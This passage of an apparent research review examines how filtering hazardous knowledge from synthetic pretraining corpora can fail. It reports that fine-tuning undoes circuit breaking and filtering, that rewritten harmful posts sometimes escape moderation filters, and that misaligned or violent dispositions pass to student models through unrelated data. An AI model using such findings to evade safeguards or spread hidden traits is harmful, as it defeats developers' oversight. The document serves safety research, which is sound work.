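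Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, the best of the later safeguards, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents could therefore remove that safeguard by accident.

*Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps isn't many, and that someone who can run 100 could easily run thousands more. It expects good training material to be harder to get than compute. The WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material might be harder to collect. But a language model could write some of that material, which would reduce this obstacle.

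A newer study, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), makes filtering look much more fragile. It compared filtering with suppression, which means training a model against a subject while the model is still learning everything else. Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as the stand-in.

1. A classifier ranked the documents in a web corpus by how medical they were. The researchers removed the top ones until they had taken out 20% of the tokens.
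2. They pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, raising the loss on the most medical of the removed documents.
3. They fine-tuned the finished models on medical papers and counted the tokens each needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

The table gives those counts. In the row for unlearning, the researchers applied RMU to a model that had already trained on filtered documents.

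| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, suppression made the attack take about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. It hardly affected how well the model predicted general text, but it made the model somewhat worse at biology. Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on, though, and every method failed during Glarou and Jaggi's attacks. On medical questions, suppression was no longer better than token filtering by the end of the attack.

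The difference from *Deep Ignorance*, whose models withstood training on 300 million tokens, probably comes mostly from what each study measured. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little to learn medicine from, but a model could learn how medical papers are written, and that alone would help it predict them. *Deep Ignorance* tested particular facts, which take more text to learn. The models also differed in size and in how much text they had trained on. The test of facts seems more relevant to hazardous knowledge, and the *DETER* result is best read as a comparison of methods.

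Suppression requires a supply of the unwanted text to train against, so a developer who had avoided generating any for a synthetic corpus would have to collect some. It also depends on an accurate classifier. If the classifier misses a hazardous document, the student trains on it as usual and never trains against it. If the classifier flags a harmless document, the student may lose that document and also be trained against its contents.

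### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that somebody gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models lacked the facts but did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

Adding circuit breaking helped because it made the models bad at using such a passage, even when it contained the answer. But every defence the researchers tried failed when they fine-tuned a model on the subject and then gave it the abstract.

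How much this weakness matters depends on what the user already has. Somebody who can find the right paper gains less from a model that summarises it than from one that knows the contents of thousands. A model that can search the web could also find the paper. The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that such a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use science for trusted users and leave it disconnected for everyone else.

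### Teaching false facts instead

*Deep Ignorance* also tested whether a model would resist fine-tuning better if it had learned wrong answers. This part of the study did use synthetic text, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced by rewriting the 24,453 papers in two ways. One version replaced advanced details with false ones that would look plausible to a layperson. The other filled the papers with irrelevant school-level cell biology until they were close to nonsense. The researchers then mixed these rewrites into the last stage of a filtered model's training.

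The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, except that the models learned slightly more slowly from fine-tuning when the test was multiple-choice. The false papers often raised the models' scores on the hazardous subject.

The researchers found this surprising, since false statements shouldn't teach facts. They suspect the text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the tests. They also point out that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the falsehoods didn't form a consistent set of beliefs.

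Another possible explanation is that some true facts survived the rewriting. Claude was instructed to preserve common knowledge in the plausible version, and a model changing details in thousands of long papers could easily miss some. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't report a check for this. Hazardous papers might therefore remain unsafe seeds for a synthetic corpus even when the teacher is instructed to falsify them, so developers would do better to delete them than to have a teacher rewrite them.

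### Filters on text that a model wrote

Synthetic text differs from web text in ways that could help or hurt a filter.

A synthetic corpus often has a uniform style. On the web, hazardous science appears mostly in scientific papers, and a classifier trained on papers may partly be recognising how they are written. In a corpus of textbooks written by one teacher model, the chapter with the hazardous detail reads just like the others, so the classifier can't use style to identify it. However, a developer can have the same teacher write as many labelled examples as the classifier needs, so it can train on text very similar to the text it will filter.

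Paraphrase is a problem mainly for keyword lists. A teacher model prompted to write for beginners may replace a technical term with a description that the keyword search won't match.

*Deep Ignorance* provides some reassuring evidence that a keyword search can catch rewritten text. To make its classifier recognise more than papers, the team had a small Llama model rewrite each threat-related paper as a lecture, an article and an exam. These rewrites also went into the test data, where they made up 7,338 of the 10,809 unwanted documents. The keyword search missed about 190 of the 10,809, so even if all of those were rewrites, it caught at least 97% of the rewrites. However, the team prompted the model to keep all technical terms in the lectures and articles, so a teacher writing for children would be a harder test.

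Another small result concerns harmful posts, where the harm comes from tone and intent as much as from facts. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which language models rewrote 200 posts that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged. The filter still flagged 184 of the rewritten posts. The other 16 may have become harmless, or they may have kept their meaning and escaped the filter.

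Anthropic's study contains a warning about testing filters on the wrong kind of text. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some, answering hazardous questions for one set and ordinary science questions for the other. They ranked several classifiers by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, was the most accurate classifier, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and was cheap enough to run on the whole corpus. Filtering with the smaller model alone lowered the WMDP score, but when Claude was added as a second check, the score rose slightly instead.

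The researchers suggest that real pretraining documents were too different from the synthetic ones in the test. A developer with a synthetic corpus could make the opposite mistake by choosing a filter based on its results on web pages. Even a test on synthetic text may be too easy if the filter only has to distinguish direct answers to hazardous questions from direct answers to harmless ones. The difficult cases are more likely to be passages where a teacher model includes one hazardous detail while explaining something else.

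None of these studies trained a language model on a filtered, fully synthetic corpus and then tested it for knowledge of the subject that was removed. The closest parallel is in image generation. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes models that produced unsafe images even though a safety filter had found none in their training collections, some of which were synthetic. Changing the filter didn't prevent this, and using real images instead of synthetic ones raised the rate of unsafe images to 23.1%. Fine-tuning on safe images alone also made the models less safe. A corpus can therefore pass its filter completely without producing a safe model. But a model could assemble an unsafe image from parts that are harmless separately, so the result is better evidence about disposition than about precise knowledge.

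### One missed passage, a hundred rewrites

Repetition is probably the most important difference between synthetic text and web text. Suppose developers filter their seeds but miss one hazardous passage, and the teacher model rewrites it 100 times, as often as SYNTH's pipeline reused each segment. If every rewrite keeps the hazardous content, a second filter that checks the generated text with 99% recall will still miss one rewrite on average.

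With $n$ rewrites and recall $r$, the expected number that remain is

$$n(1 - r) = 100 \times 0.01 = 1$$

If the filter's errors are independent, so that missing one rewrite says nothing about the others, the chance that at least one remains is

$$1 - r^n = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A filter that sounds nearly perfect would therefore miss at least one copy of the passage more often than not. But usually only one or two copies would remain, and a student model may not learn much from those.

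The filter's errors are unlikely to be independent, however. The same teacher wrote all the rewrites, which describe the same thing and probably share many words. If the filter misses one, it will probably miss others. Correlated errors change how the remaining copies are distributed, but not the expected number of them.

The teacher might turn 1,000 missed passages, each containing a different hazardous fact, into 100,000 rewrites. A filter with an average recall of 99% would leave about 1,000 of these rewrites in the corpus.

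| How the errors fall | Facts that get through | Copies of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | About 630 | Mostly one or two |
| The filter misses half the rewrites for 2% of the facts, and none for the rest | About 20 | About 50 |
| The filter catches or misses all the rewrites of a fact together | About 10 | 100 |

With strong correlation, far fewer facts get through, but the student's training data repeats each one dozens of times in different words, much as a developer would do to teach a fact on purpose. If the student needs many repetitions to learn something, ten facts with 100 copies each are worse than the independent case, where 630 facts have one or two copies each. If the student is large enough to learn from a single example, the independent case is worse. Recall is the same in all three cases, so a developer who knows only the recall can't tell which one applies.

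The 99% figure is also too optimistic here, because it is an average over all unwanted text. The first filter already missed these passages, so they are probably harder to recognise than most. If the second filter caught only 70% of their rewrites, about 30 copies of each would remain.

Using a different kind of filter at each stage should help, but perhaps not much. When Chen and colleagues added a list of hazardous names to their fine-tuned classifier, so that either could flag a document, the results didn't consistently improve. They suggest the classifier was already catching most of what the list would have caught.

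Correlation also makes recall harder to measure. If a filter catches all 300 of 300 independent examples of unwanted text, a developer can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 99%. But 300 rewrites of three passages provide an amount of evidence closer to that of three independent examples than 300. A fair test needs many different facts, with a few rewrites of each.

### Filtering the seeds first

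Let $H$ be the number of hazardous seeds, $s$ the recall of the filter on the seeds and $r$ the recall of the filter on the generated text. If the errors at the two stages are independent, the expected number of hazardous documents in the finished corpus is

$$H(1 - s) \times n(1 - r)$$

With 1,000 hazardous seeds and 100 rewrites of each, an unfiltered corpus contains 100,000 hazardous documents. Either filter alone, with 99% recall, reduces this to about 1,000. Using both reduces it to about 10 if their misses are independent. If the second filter misses everything the first one missed, it removes nothing more and about 1,000 remain.

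The formula treats the two filters alike, but there are several reasons to start with the seeds.

Deleting a hazardous seed removes all of its rewrites, including any that would have been hard to recognize as hazardous. Because the seed collection is much smaller, a developer can also use a slower, better classifier and have people review the uncertain cases, so $s$ can be higher than $r$. Seeds are usually human-written, like the text on which researchers have tested filters. Deleting a seed also saves the cost of generating 100 documents that would later be discarded.

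False alarms do more harm at this stage, because wrongly deleting a harmless seed also loses everything the teacher would have written from it. This may not matter much for a broad collection, because other seeds will cover similar topics. If it does matter, the developer can have people review the flagged seeds, which would be impossible for billions of tokens of generated text.

Keeping a record of which seed each document came from makes the second filter more useful as well. A developer could delete all the rewrites of a seed once the filter has flagged, say, five of them. If the filter recognised only a fifth of a hazardous seed's 100 rewrites, it would still flag about 20, and all 100 would be deleted. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and independent errors, only about 0.3% of harmless seeds would reach five flags. But false alarms will also be correlated. For example, all the rewrites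 of that basketball article might mention the pandemic. This method also fails if the filter recognises none of a seed's rewrites, which only a better seed filter could fix.

The generated text still needs a filter for facts that the teacher adds from memory. The teacher may mention the same fact in documents on different topics, so the records won't group those documents together, and the filter has to recognise the fact in each one separately.

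## Traits that pass through text which never mentions them

A filter can only remove text it can recognise. In the best-known case of subliminal learning, a student model develops a preference for owls after training on lists of numbers, which contain nothing obvious for a filter to detect. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature* published their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

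Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory experiments that only approximate the leakage of hazardous knowledge. The training text is synthetic, but the traits are mostly preferences for a particular animal, and most of the student models were already pretrained when they trained on the teacher's text.

### The owl experiment

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure, in which the teacher and the student are copies of the same model.

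1. Researchers give one copy a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every request, such as "You love owls". This copy is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. One prompt gives 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more values. The teacher's answer begins 654, 823, 571.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
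4. They fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining prompts and answers. The student never receives the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

Cloud and colleagues found that the student often acquires the teacher's preference. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) replicated this with cats in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 number lists, then asked for its favourite animal 2,000 times. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers and the student in 91.1%. A control student, trained on lists from a teacher without the system prompt, chose them in 2.9%, so training on number lists alone doesn't explain the increase.

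The format filter keeps words out of the training data, but numbers can also have associations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had another language model check the number lists for hidden references to cats. The model's instructions mentioned 9 (for nine lives), 18 (for the hours a cat sleeps) and 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard computer code. Students trained on the lists that passed still acquired the preference for cats.

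Cloud and colleagues also tested whether particular numbers were acting as a code. They shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's answers, which kept the same numbers in the dataset but destroyed their order and their connection to the prompts. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that transfer to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, then fell sharply. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the signal was in the sequences, not in the individual numbers.

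### Code, reasoning and misaligned behaviour

Synthetic corpora contain few lists of random numbers, so the other versions of the experiment matter more to people who build these corpora. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect with code and written-out reasoning, and with teachers they had fine-tuned, rather than prompted, to have a preference. Blank and colleagues reproduced the code version after deleting every sample that contained "cat" and having a language model search the rest for subtler references. They got a weaker effect with a fine-tuned teacher, and the student chose cats 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data.

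Li and colleagues had the same cat-loving teacher write other kinds of text. A student trained on its number lists chose cats 90.8% of the time, compared with 63.1% for short replies to strings of random words and 34.3% for answers to medical questions. The medical result is the most relevant to a textbook-like corpus, but it may be inflated. The researchers instructed the teacher in its system prompt to imbue its answers with its love of cats, and they filtered out only answers containing "cat" or "cats", so mentions of kittens or purring could have remained.

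Kitkana and Arora (2026) note in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what the developers intended, can also pass from teacher to student. In the Live Science article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Hughes (2026) reported that models had picked up violent tendencies, which are dispositions rather than knowledge, from training data with no references to violence. A developer who read such a dataset in full would have no reason to reject it.

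The effect is also unreliable. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tested prompted teachers on four models and found meaningful transfer in only one. Transfer failed when the trait was a whole statement, such as "AI is superior to humans".

A student may also learn a trait that is close to the teacher's but not the same. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much the student's probability of each possible answer grew during training. When the teacher's favourite colour was emerald, the probability of "green" could grow more than that of "emerald". In 75% of 900 tests, the probability of at least one other answer from the same category grew more than that of the teacher's own answer. They found similar patterns when the teachers wrote chemical symbols, solutions to maths problems or Python code. A developer who tests only for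 the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss much of what the student has learned.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of traits when the teacher and student started from different random parameters. They concluded that transfer through numbers requires a shared base model. A much simpler network helps explain why the starting point matters.

### A skill passed on through meaningless outputs

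Cloud and colleagues also ran a version with handwritten digits, and Kitkana and Arora repeated it with 100 random starts. Their small network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no assigned meaning.

1. They trained the teacher to read 50,000 images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The three extra outputs changed as well, because they depend on the same internal layers.
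2. They gave the student the random parameters that the teacher had started from, and trained it to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of pure noise.
3. They tested the student on real digits, using the ten digit outputs that it had never trained on.

The student had trained on no digit images, no labels and none of the teacher's digit predictions. It classified 55% of the test images correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. In a variant with 20 extra outputs, Li and colleagues measured 75% accuracy when the two networks started from the same weights and 9.5% when they didn't.

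This result bears more directly on hazardous knowledge than the owl result does, because the student acquired a skill. It is also stranger than Hinton and colleagues' result with threes, because their teacher's probabilities reflected how much each image resembled a three, whereas the extra outputs here mean nothing outside this one network. However, the student trained on the outputs' exact values, not on text.

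### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues explained why the shared starting point matters with an argument about a single small training step. A simplified version of the argument requires only basic calculus.

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from. Training then changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. For any input, let $f(\theta)$ be the model's outputs and let $J$ be their derivative with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$, which measures how much a small change in each weight changes each output. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's initial outputs by about $J\Delta$.

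The student now takes one small step to reduce the squared difference

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + \Delta) \rVert^2$$

At a learning rate $\eta$, that step is

$$\delta = \eta J^\top J \Delta$$

To compare the step with the teacher's own movement, take their inner product. It is positive if the two point broadly the same way, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions:

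$$\Delta^\top \delta = \eta\,\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. This is true for any input, including random noise.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with $\Delta = (0.2, 0.1)$, $J = (1, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The teacher's output is higher than the student's by $J\Delta = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$. The student's step is $0.5 \times 0.3 \times (1, 1) = (0.15, 0.15)$, and its inner product with $\Delta$ is $0.15 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.1 = 0.045$.

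If the teacher's weight change $\Delta$ came from a single small training step on digits, it points in the direction that lowers the loss on digits fastest. Any small student step whose inner product with $\Delta$ is positive then lowers that loss too, so the student gets slightly better at digits by imitating outputs unrelated to digits.

### What the argument does not cover

The guarantee applies to the teacher's overall change, not to every trait that came with it. After the step in the example, the student's output matches the teacher's exactly, so the student can learn nothing more from this input. But the student's weights have moved by (0.15, 0.15) and the teacher's by (0.2, 0.1). If a trait depends on the first weight minus 1.5 times the second, it has risen by 0.05 in the teacher and fallen by 0.075 in the student. The inner product can also be zero, and then the student learns nothing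 from that input. A positive value doesn't show how much the student's behaviour will change.

Real training takes thousands of steps, and the derivative $J$ changes along the way, so Kitkana and Arora measured whether the student's steps kept lowering the loss on digits. On average, 78% of the steps pointed in a direction that lowered it, but the alignment was weak. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.0075. When they removed the helpful component from each step, the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell from 55% to 10%. The weak alignment therefore caused the learning, at least in this network.

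The argument fits the owl experiment less well because it applies directly only to teachers that have been trained further. The owl teacher was given a system prompt, which changes the numbers it writes but not its weights, so $\Delta$ is zero. The experiment also differs from the argument because the student trains on written text, which is only a noisy sample of the teacher's probabilities, and a filter has removed some of the answers.

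If the student starts from different weights, the inner product becomes $\eta\,(J'\Delta)^\top r$, where $J'$ is the student's own derivative and $r$ is the gap between the two models' outputs. This is no longer a square, so it can be positive or negative. The argument then can't be used to predict whether transfer will happen, but it doesn't rule transfer out.

### Which numbers contain the signal

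Several groups have tried to explain how training on numbers can make a model favor owls. In *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning* (2025), Zur and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the model's final layer. This layer scores far more tokens than the model has internal dimensions, so the scores can't all vary independently. Raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of "087". A teacher model that favors owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student trained on "087" would become more likely to say "owl".

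According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues later got transfer even when they trained students only on tokens without such a link. They pointed instead to divergence tokens. If an owl-loving teacher and a lion-loving teacher continue the same list of numbers, they would write the same next token at most positions and different ones at only a few. Schrodi and colleagues found that the student learns most of the teacher's preference from these few positions. This narrows down where the signal is but doesn't explain how a choice between two numbers affects a favourite animal.

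The connections may be accidents of the model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy model as both teacher and student. If the signal depended on meaningful associations, such as cats with the number nine, noise should have weakened it. Instead, the shift in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. They take this as strong evidence that meaningless connections play a large part, but not that they are the whole explanation.

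A preliminary research note by Long and Paulo (2026), *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, found similar evidence without using a teacher model. They started with lists of uniformly random numbers and calculated how much training on each number would push a small Llama model towards choosing elephants. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but left the 27% least favourable numbers out of the loss. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Leaving out the most favourable numbers instead reduced it to almost zero.

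The effect didn't depend only on a few special numbers. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers and left out one tenth at a time, the elephant rate changed gradually from one end of the ranking to the other. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between models built with the same recipe but different random seeds. The effect of a list of numbers therefore depends on which model trains on it, so a reviewer would be able to infer little from the text alone.

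### The steering-vector account

In June 2026, Blank and colleagues proposed an explanation for how the student acquires the preference. As a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it talk about cats. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning builds a similar vector into the student.

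They calculated both vectors by averaging over many prompts $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{average of } \big[h_{\text{original}}(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \text{average of } \big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

Here $h$ stands for a model's activations. The first vector is the shift that the system prompt causes, and the second is the shift that fine-tuning causes. As training went on, the student's shift increasingly lined up with the teacher's, while a control student's shift hardly did.

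Blank and colleagues then removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, leaving the system prompt in place, and the students acquired almost none of the preference. They also undid the student's shift along its own vector after training, which removed more than half of the preference.

This account would explain how meaningless text can transmit a meaningful trait. Adding a cat vector makes a model mention cats where the subject allows, and also changes which numbers it chooses, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes the mentions of cats, but the student still learns to reproduce the changed numbers. It can do so by acquiring the vector, which also gives it a liking for cats. In a different model, the same changes wouldn't correspond to a cat vector. The account also explains how a teacher can pass on a trait when its own weights haven't changed. A prompt shifts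 the teacher's activations, and training turns that shift into a change in the student's weights.

It also predicts which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to their Qwen model never made it choose the animal, and students of teachers that preferred those animals didn't acquire the preference.

Other results are harder to reconcile with it. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of teachers with an added steering vector learned to imitate that vector, but students of prompted teachers didn't, even though they acquired the preference at least as strongly. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests to talk about an animal, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the system prompt's effect just before the model wrote numbers. But Hadley and Gultepe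 also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, which a difference in measurement wouldn't explain. Tang and colleagues found that how well a vector worked no longer predicted transfer once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

In Blank and colleagues' Qwen model, adding the student's vector to the original model reproduced only part of the preference, and they don't claim a complete explanation.

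### The kernel account

In September 2026, Li and colleagues returned to the digit network and extended the argument about a single step. They used a kernel, which here measures how much a training step on one input changes a model's response to another, to trace how a step on a noise image changes the student's scores for a real digit.

If both models share a start and the teacher has taken one step, the change in the student's digit scores $z$ is approximately

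$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top \nabla_z \ell, \qquad M = W_z K W_h^\top$$

The last factor, $\nabla_z \ell$, is the slope of the teacher's loss on that digit, so its negative points towards the right answer. $K$ is the kernel for the layers that all the outputs share. $W_z$ and $W_h$ are the final weights that turn those layers' activity into digit scores and extra outputs, and $\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the learning rates. Multiplying by $MM^\top$ can shrink or tilt the push towards the right answer but can't reverse it, for the same reason that $\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2$ can't be negative.

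The formula also predicts when transfer will be strong or weak. With very few extra outputs, $W_h$ transmits little information. If the noise image and the digit involve unrelated parts of the network, $K$ is close to zero and almost nothing transfers. Li and colleagues' experiments fit both predictions. Accuracy rose sharply between one and ten extra outputs, then levelled off. The student learned more from random noise than from real images of digits, presumably because noise activates more of the network. Transfer also depended on the shared layers. A student that could adjust only those layers reached 73% accuracy, while one that could adjust only the weights of the extra outputs did no better than an untrained network.

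For training with many steps, Li and colleagues split the student's change into three parts:

- a part that always points towards the teacher's skill
- an error from the gradual drift of the weights
- interference from the teacher's other training examples.

They argue that the drift and the interference average out over time while the useful part accumulates. This fits the weak but persistent alignment that Kitkana and Arora measured, but it is an assumption about the errors that the formula doesn't prove.

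The argument applies more loosely to language models. Li and colleagues treat the teacher's next-token outputs as the extra outputs and point out that a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens isn't a bottleneck. They found that number lists transmit a preference better than medical answers, which fits the idea that varied inputs work best but could have other causes. They also call a shared starting point a strict prerequisite. This was true of their digit network but isn't true of language models in general.

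### How the student trains

Whether a student model acquires a trait depends heavily on how researchers fine-tune it. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts each weight update to a small number of directions (the rank). Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three models when they fine-tuned all the weights without this restriction.

Feng and colleagues found that a student could acquire a teacher's preference even when training adjusted every weight, as pretraining does, though this took orders of magnitude more data than for a student with a rank of 2. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with every weight free chose cats 3% of the time, while a student with a rank of 1 chose them 87% of the time. Adding more distinct examples strengthened transfer, but repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect.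 A synthetic pretraining corpus contains an enormous number of distinct examples, so a failure to transfer on small datasets is weak evidence that the corpus would be safe.

Feng and colleagues also found that penalising large changes to the weights, a standard way to limit how much fine-tuning alters a model, made transfer stronger. They suggest that such penalties favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to predict the numbers than memorising them.

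Researchers also disagree about the training algorithm. Blank and colleagues found that transfer needed an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small model without that adjustment, using the simplest algorithm and training every weight.

### Transfer between different models

Before October 2026, there was already some reason to doubt that teacher and student must share a base model. Feng and colleagues cite work by Draganov and colleagues in which preferences passed between different models through ordinary written answers, although later researchers found subtle traces of the preferences in that text. Schrodi and colleagues had found a few modest cases of transfer between different models through number lists.

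In October, Tang and colleagues published the most systematic test. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models whose members differ in known ways. Some Pythia models started from the same random weights but received their training data in a different order, and some OLMo models trained on different corpora. The researchers fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, filtered the number lists these teachers generated, and trained students on the lists under many settings. They compared each student with control students trained on lists from a model without the preference.

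The table gives the share of runs in which the student was more likely than every control to name the animal. The other columns show by how many percentage points those students exceeded their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs | Largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
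| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same start, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different start, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, different start and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

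The lower percentages are still far above chance. For Pythia models with a different start and data order, 5,010 runs beat every control, whereas chance would rarely produce more than about 590. So models don't need to share a start, corpus, size or architecture for a trait to pass between them.

This overturns the conclusion Cloud and colleagues drew from their negative results, but it doesn't contradict the argument about a single step. That argument implies that a shared start should help. Evidently it does, since the typical gain in Pythia fell from 35 points to less than one when both the start and the data order changed. Choosing a teacher from another model family should therefore greatly weaken subliminal learning but not rule it out. The largest gains are less worrying than they look, because the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough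 to harm the student's general command of language. The OLMo students showed little of this harm, and their gains were smaller.

Transfer can survive a change of model, perhaps partly because some of the signal is simpler than Cloud and colleagues thought. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers, then made new lists by drawing numbers at those frequencies, ignoring the prompt and the neighbouring numbers. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. How much of the signal is in the number frequencies seems to depend on the model.

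They also trained students on a teacher's probabilities. The students wrote the text, and the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next token. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including a pair from two generations of Qwen. As in the Canberra example, much of this transfer came through the probabilities of words that were not written, here animal names. In a related test that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing the animal names sharply reduced the transfer between copies of the same model and almost eliminated it between a smaller Pythia teacher and a larger student.

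A student trained on a fully synthetic corpus usually starts from random weights. Tang and colleagues tested copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining. When they trained students on probabilities, fully pretrained teachers passed almost nothing to a student that had completed only 2,000 of its 143,000 pretraining steps, but students became receptive by about 4,000 steps. When they used number lists, transfer between copies from the same stage stayed weak for much longer and then rose sharply. A new student is therefore probably unreceptive at first, but it could become receptive before it has seen most of the teacher's text.

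## Judging what hidden signals can carry and how to block them

A corpus meant to exclude hazardous knowledge could still leak it if text can pass on a fact it never states, such as a substance's melting point. That possibility matters much more than a student model picking up a harmless liking for owls. No one seems to have published a test of whether a student can learn a real fact from unrelated text. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments that used stand-ins for such facts, in which the student could pick up an arbitrary rule, a random label or a memorised passage.

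### An arbitrary rule

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a teacher model a rule that turns four whole numbers into four others. The rule came from a small network with random parameters, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The researchers then trained student models from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, after removing digits and any words connected with the task from both the text and the teacher's probabilities.

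They scored each model with $R^2$, which compares its predictions $\hat{y}_i$ with the right answers $y_i$ and their average $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always gives the average answer scores 0.

| Model | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0.38 |
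| Simple linear formula fitted to the rule | 0.27 |
| Student trained on the teacher's written text | 0.00 |

The student trained on probabilities learned part of the rule, including a little more than a linear formula can express. Two other random rules gave weaker effects. The student trained on written text learned nothing about the rule, but it did pick up the habit of answering with four whole numbers every time, whereas the original model had done so in only 3 of 3,000 answers.

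An arbitrary rule is a fairly good stand-in for a fact such as the name of Australia's capital, because a student can't deduce either from other things it knows. But the teacher had practised one regular function tens of thousands of times, and it may have read an obscure fact in only a few dozen documents, so an isolated fact is probably harder to pass on.

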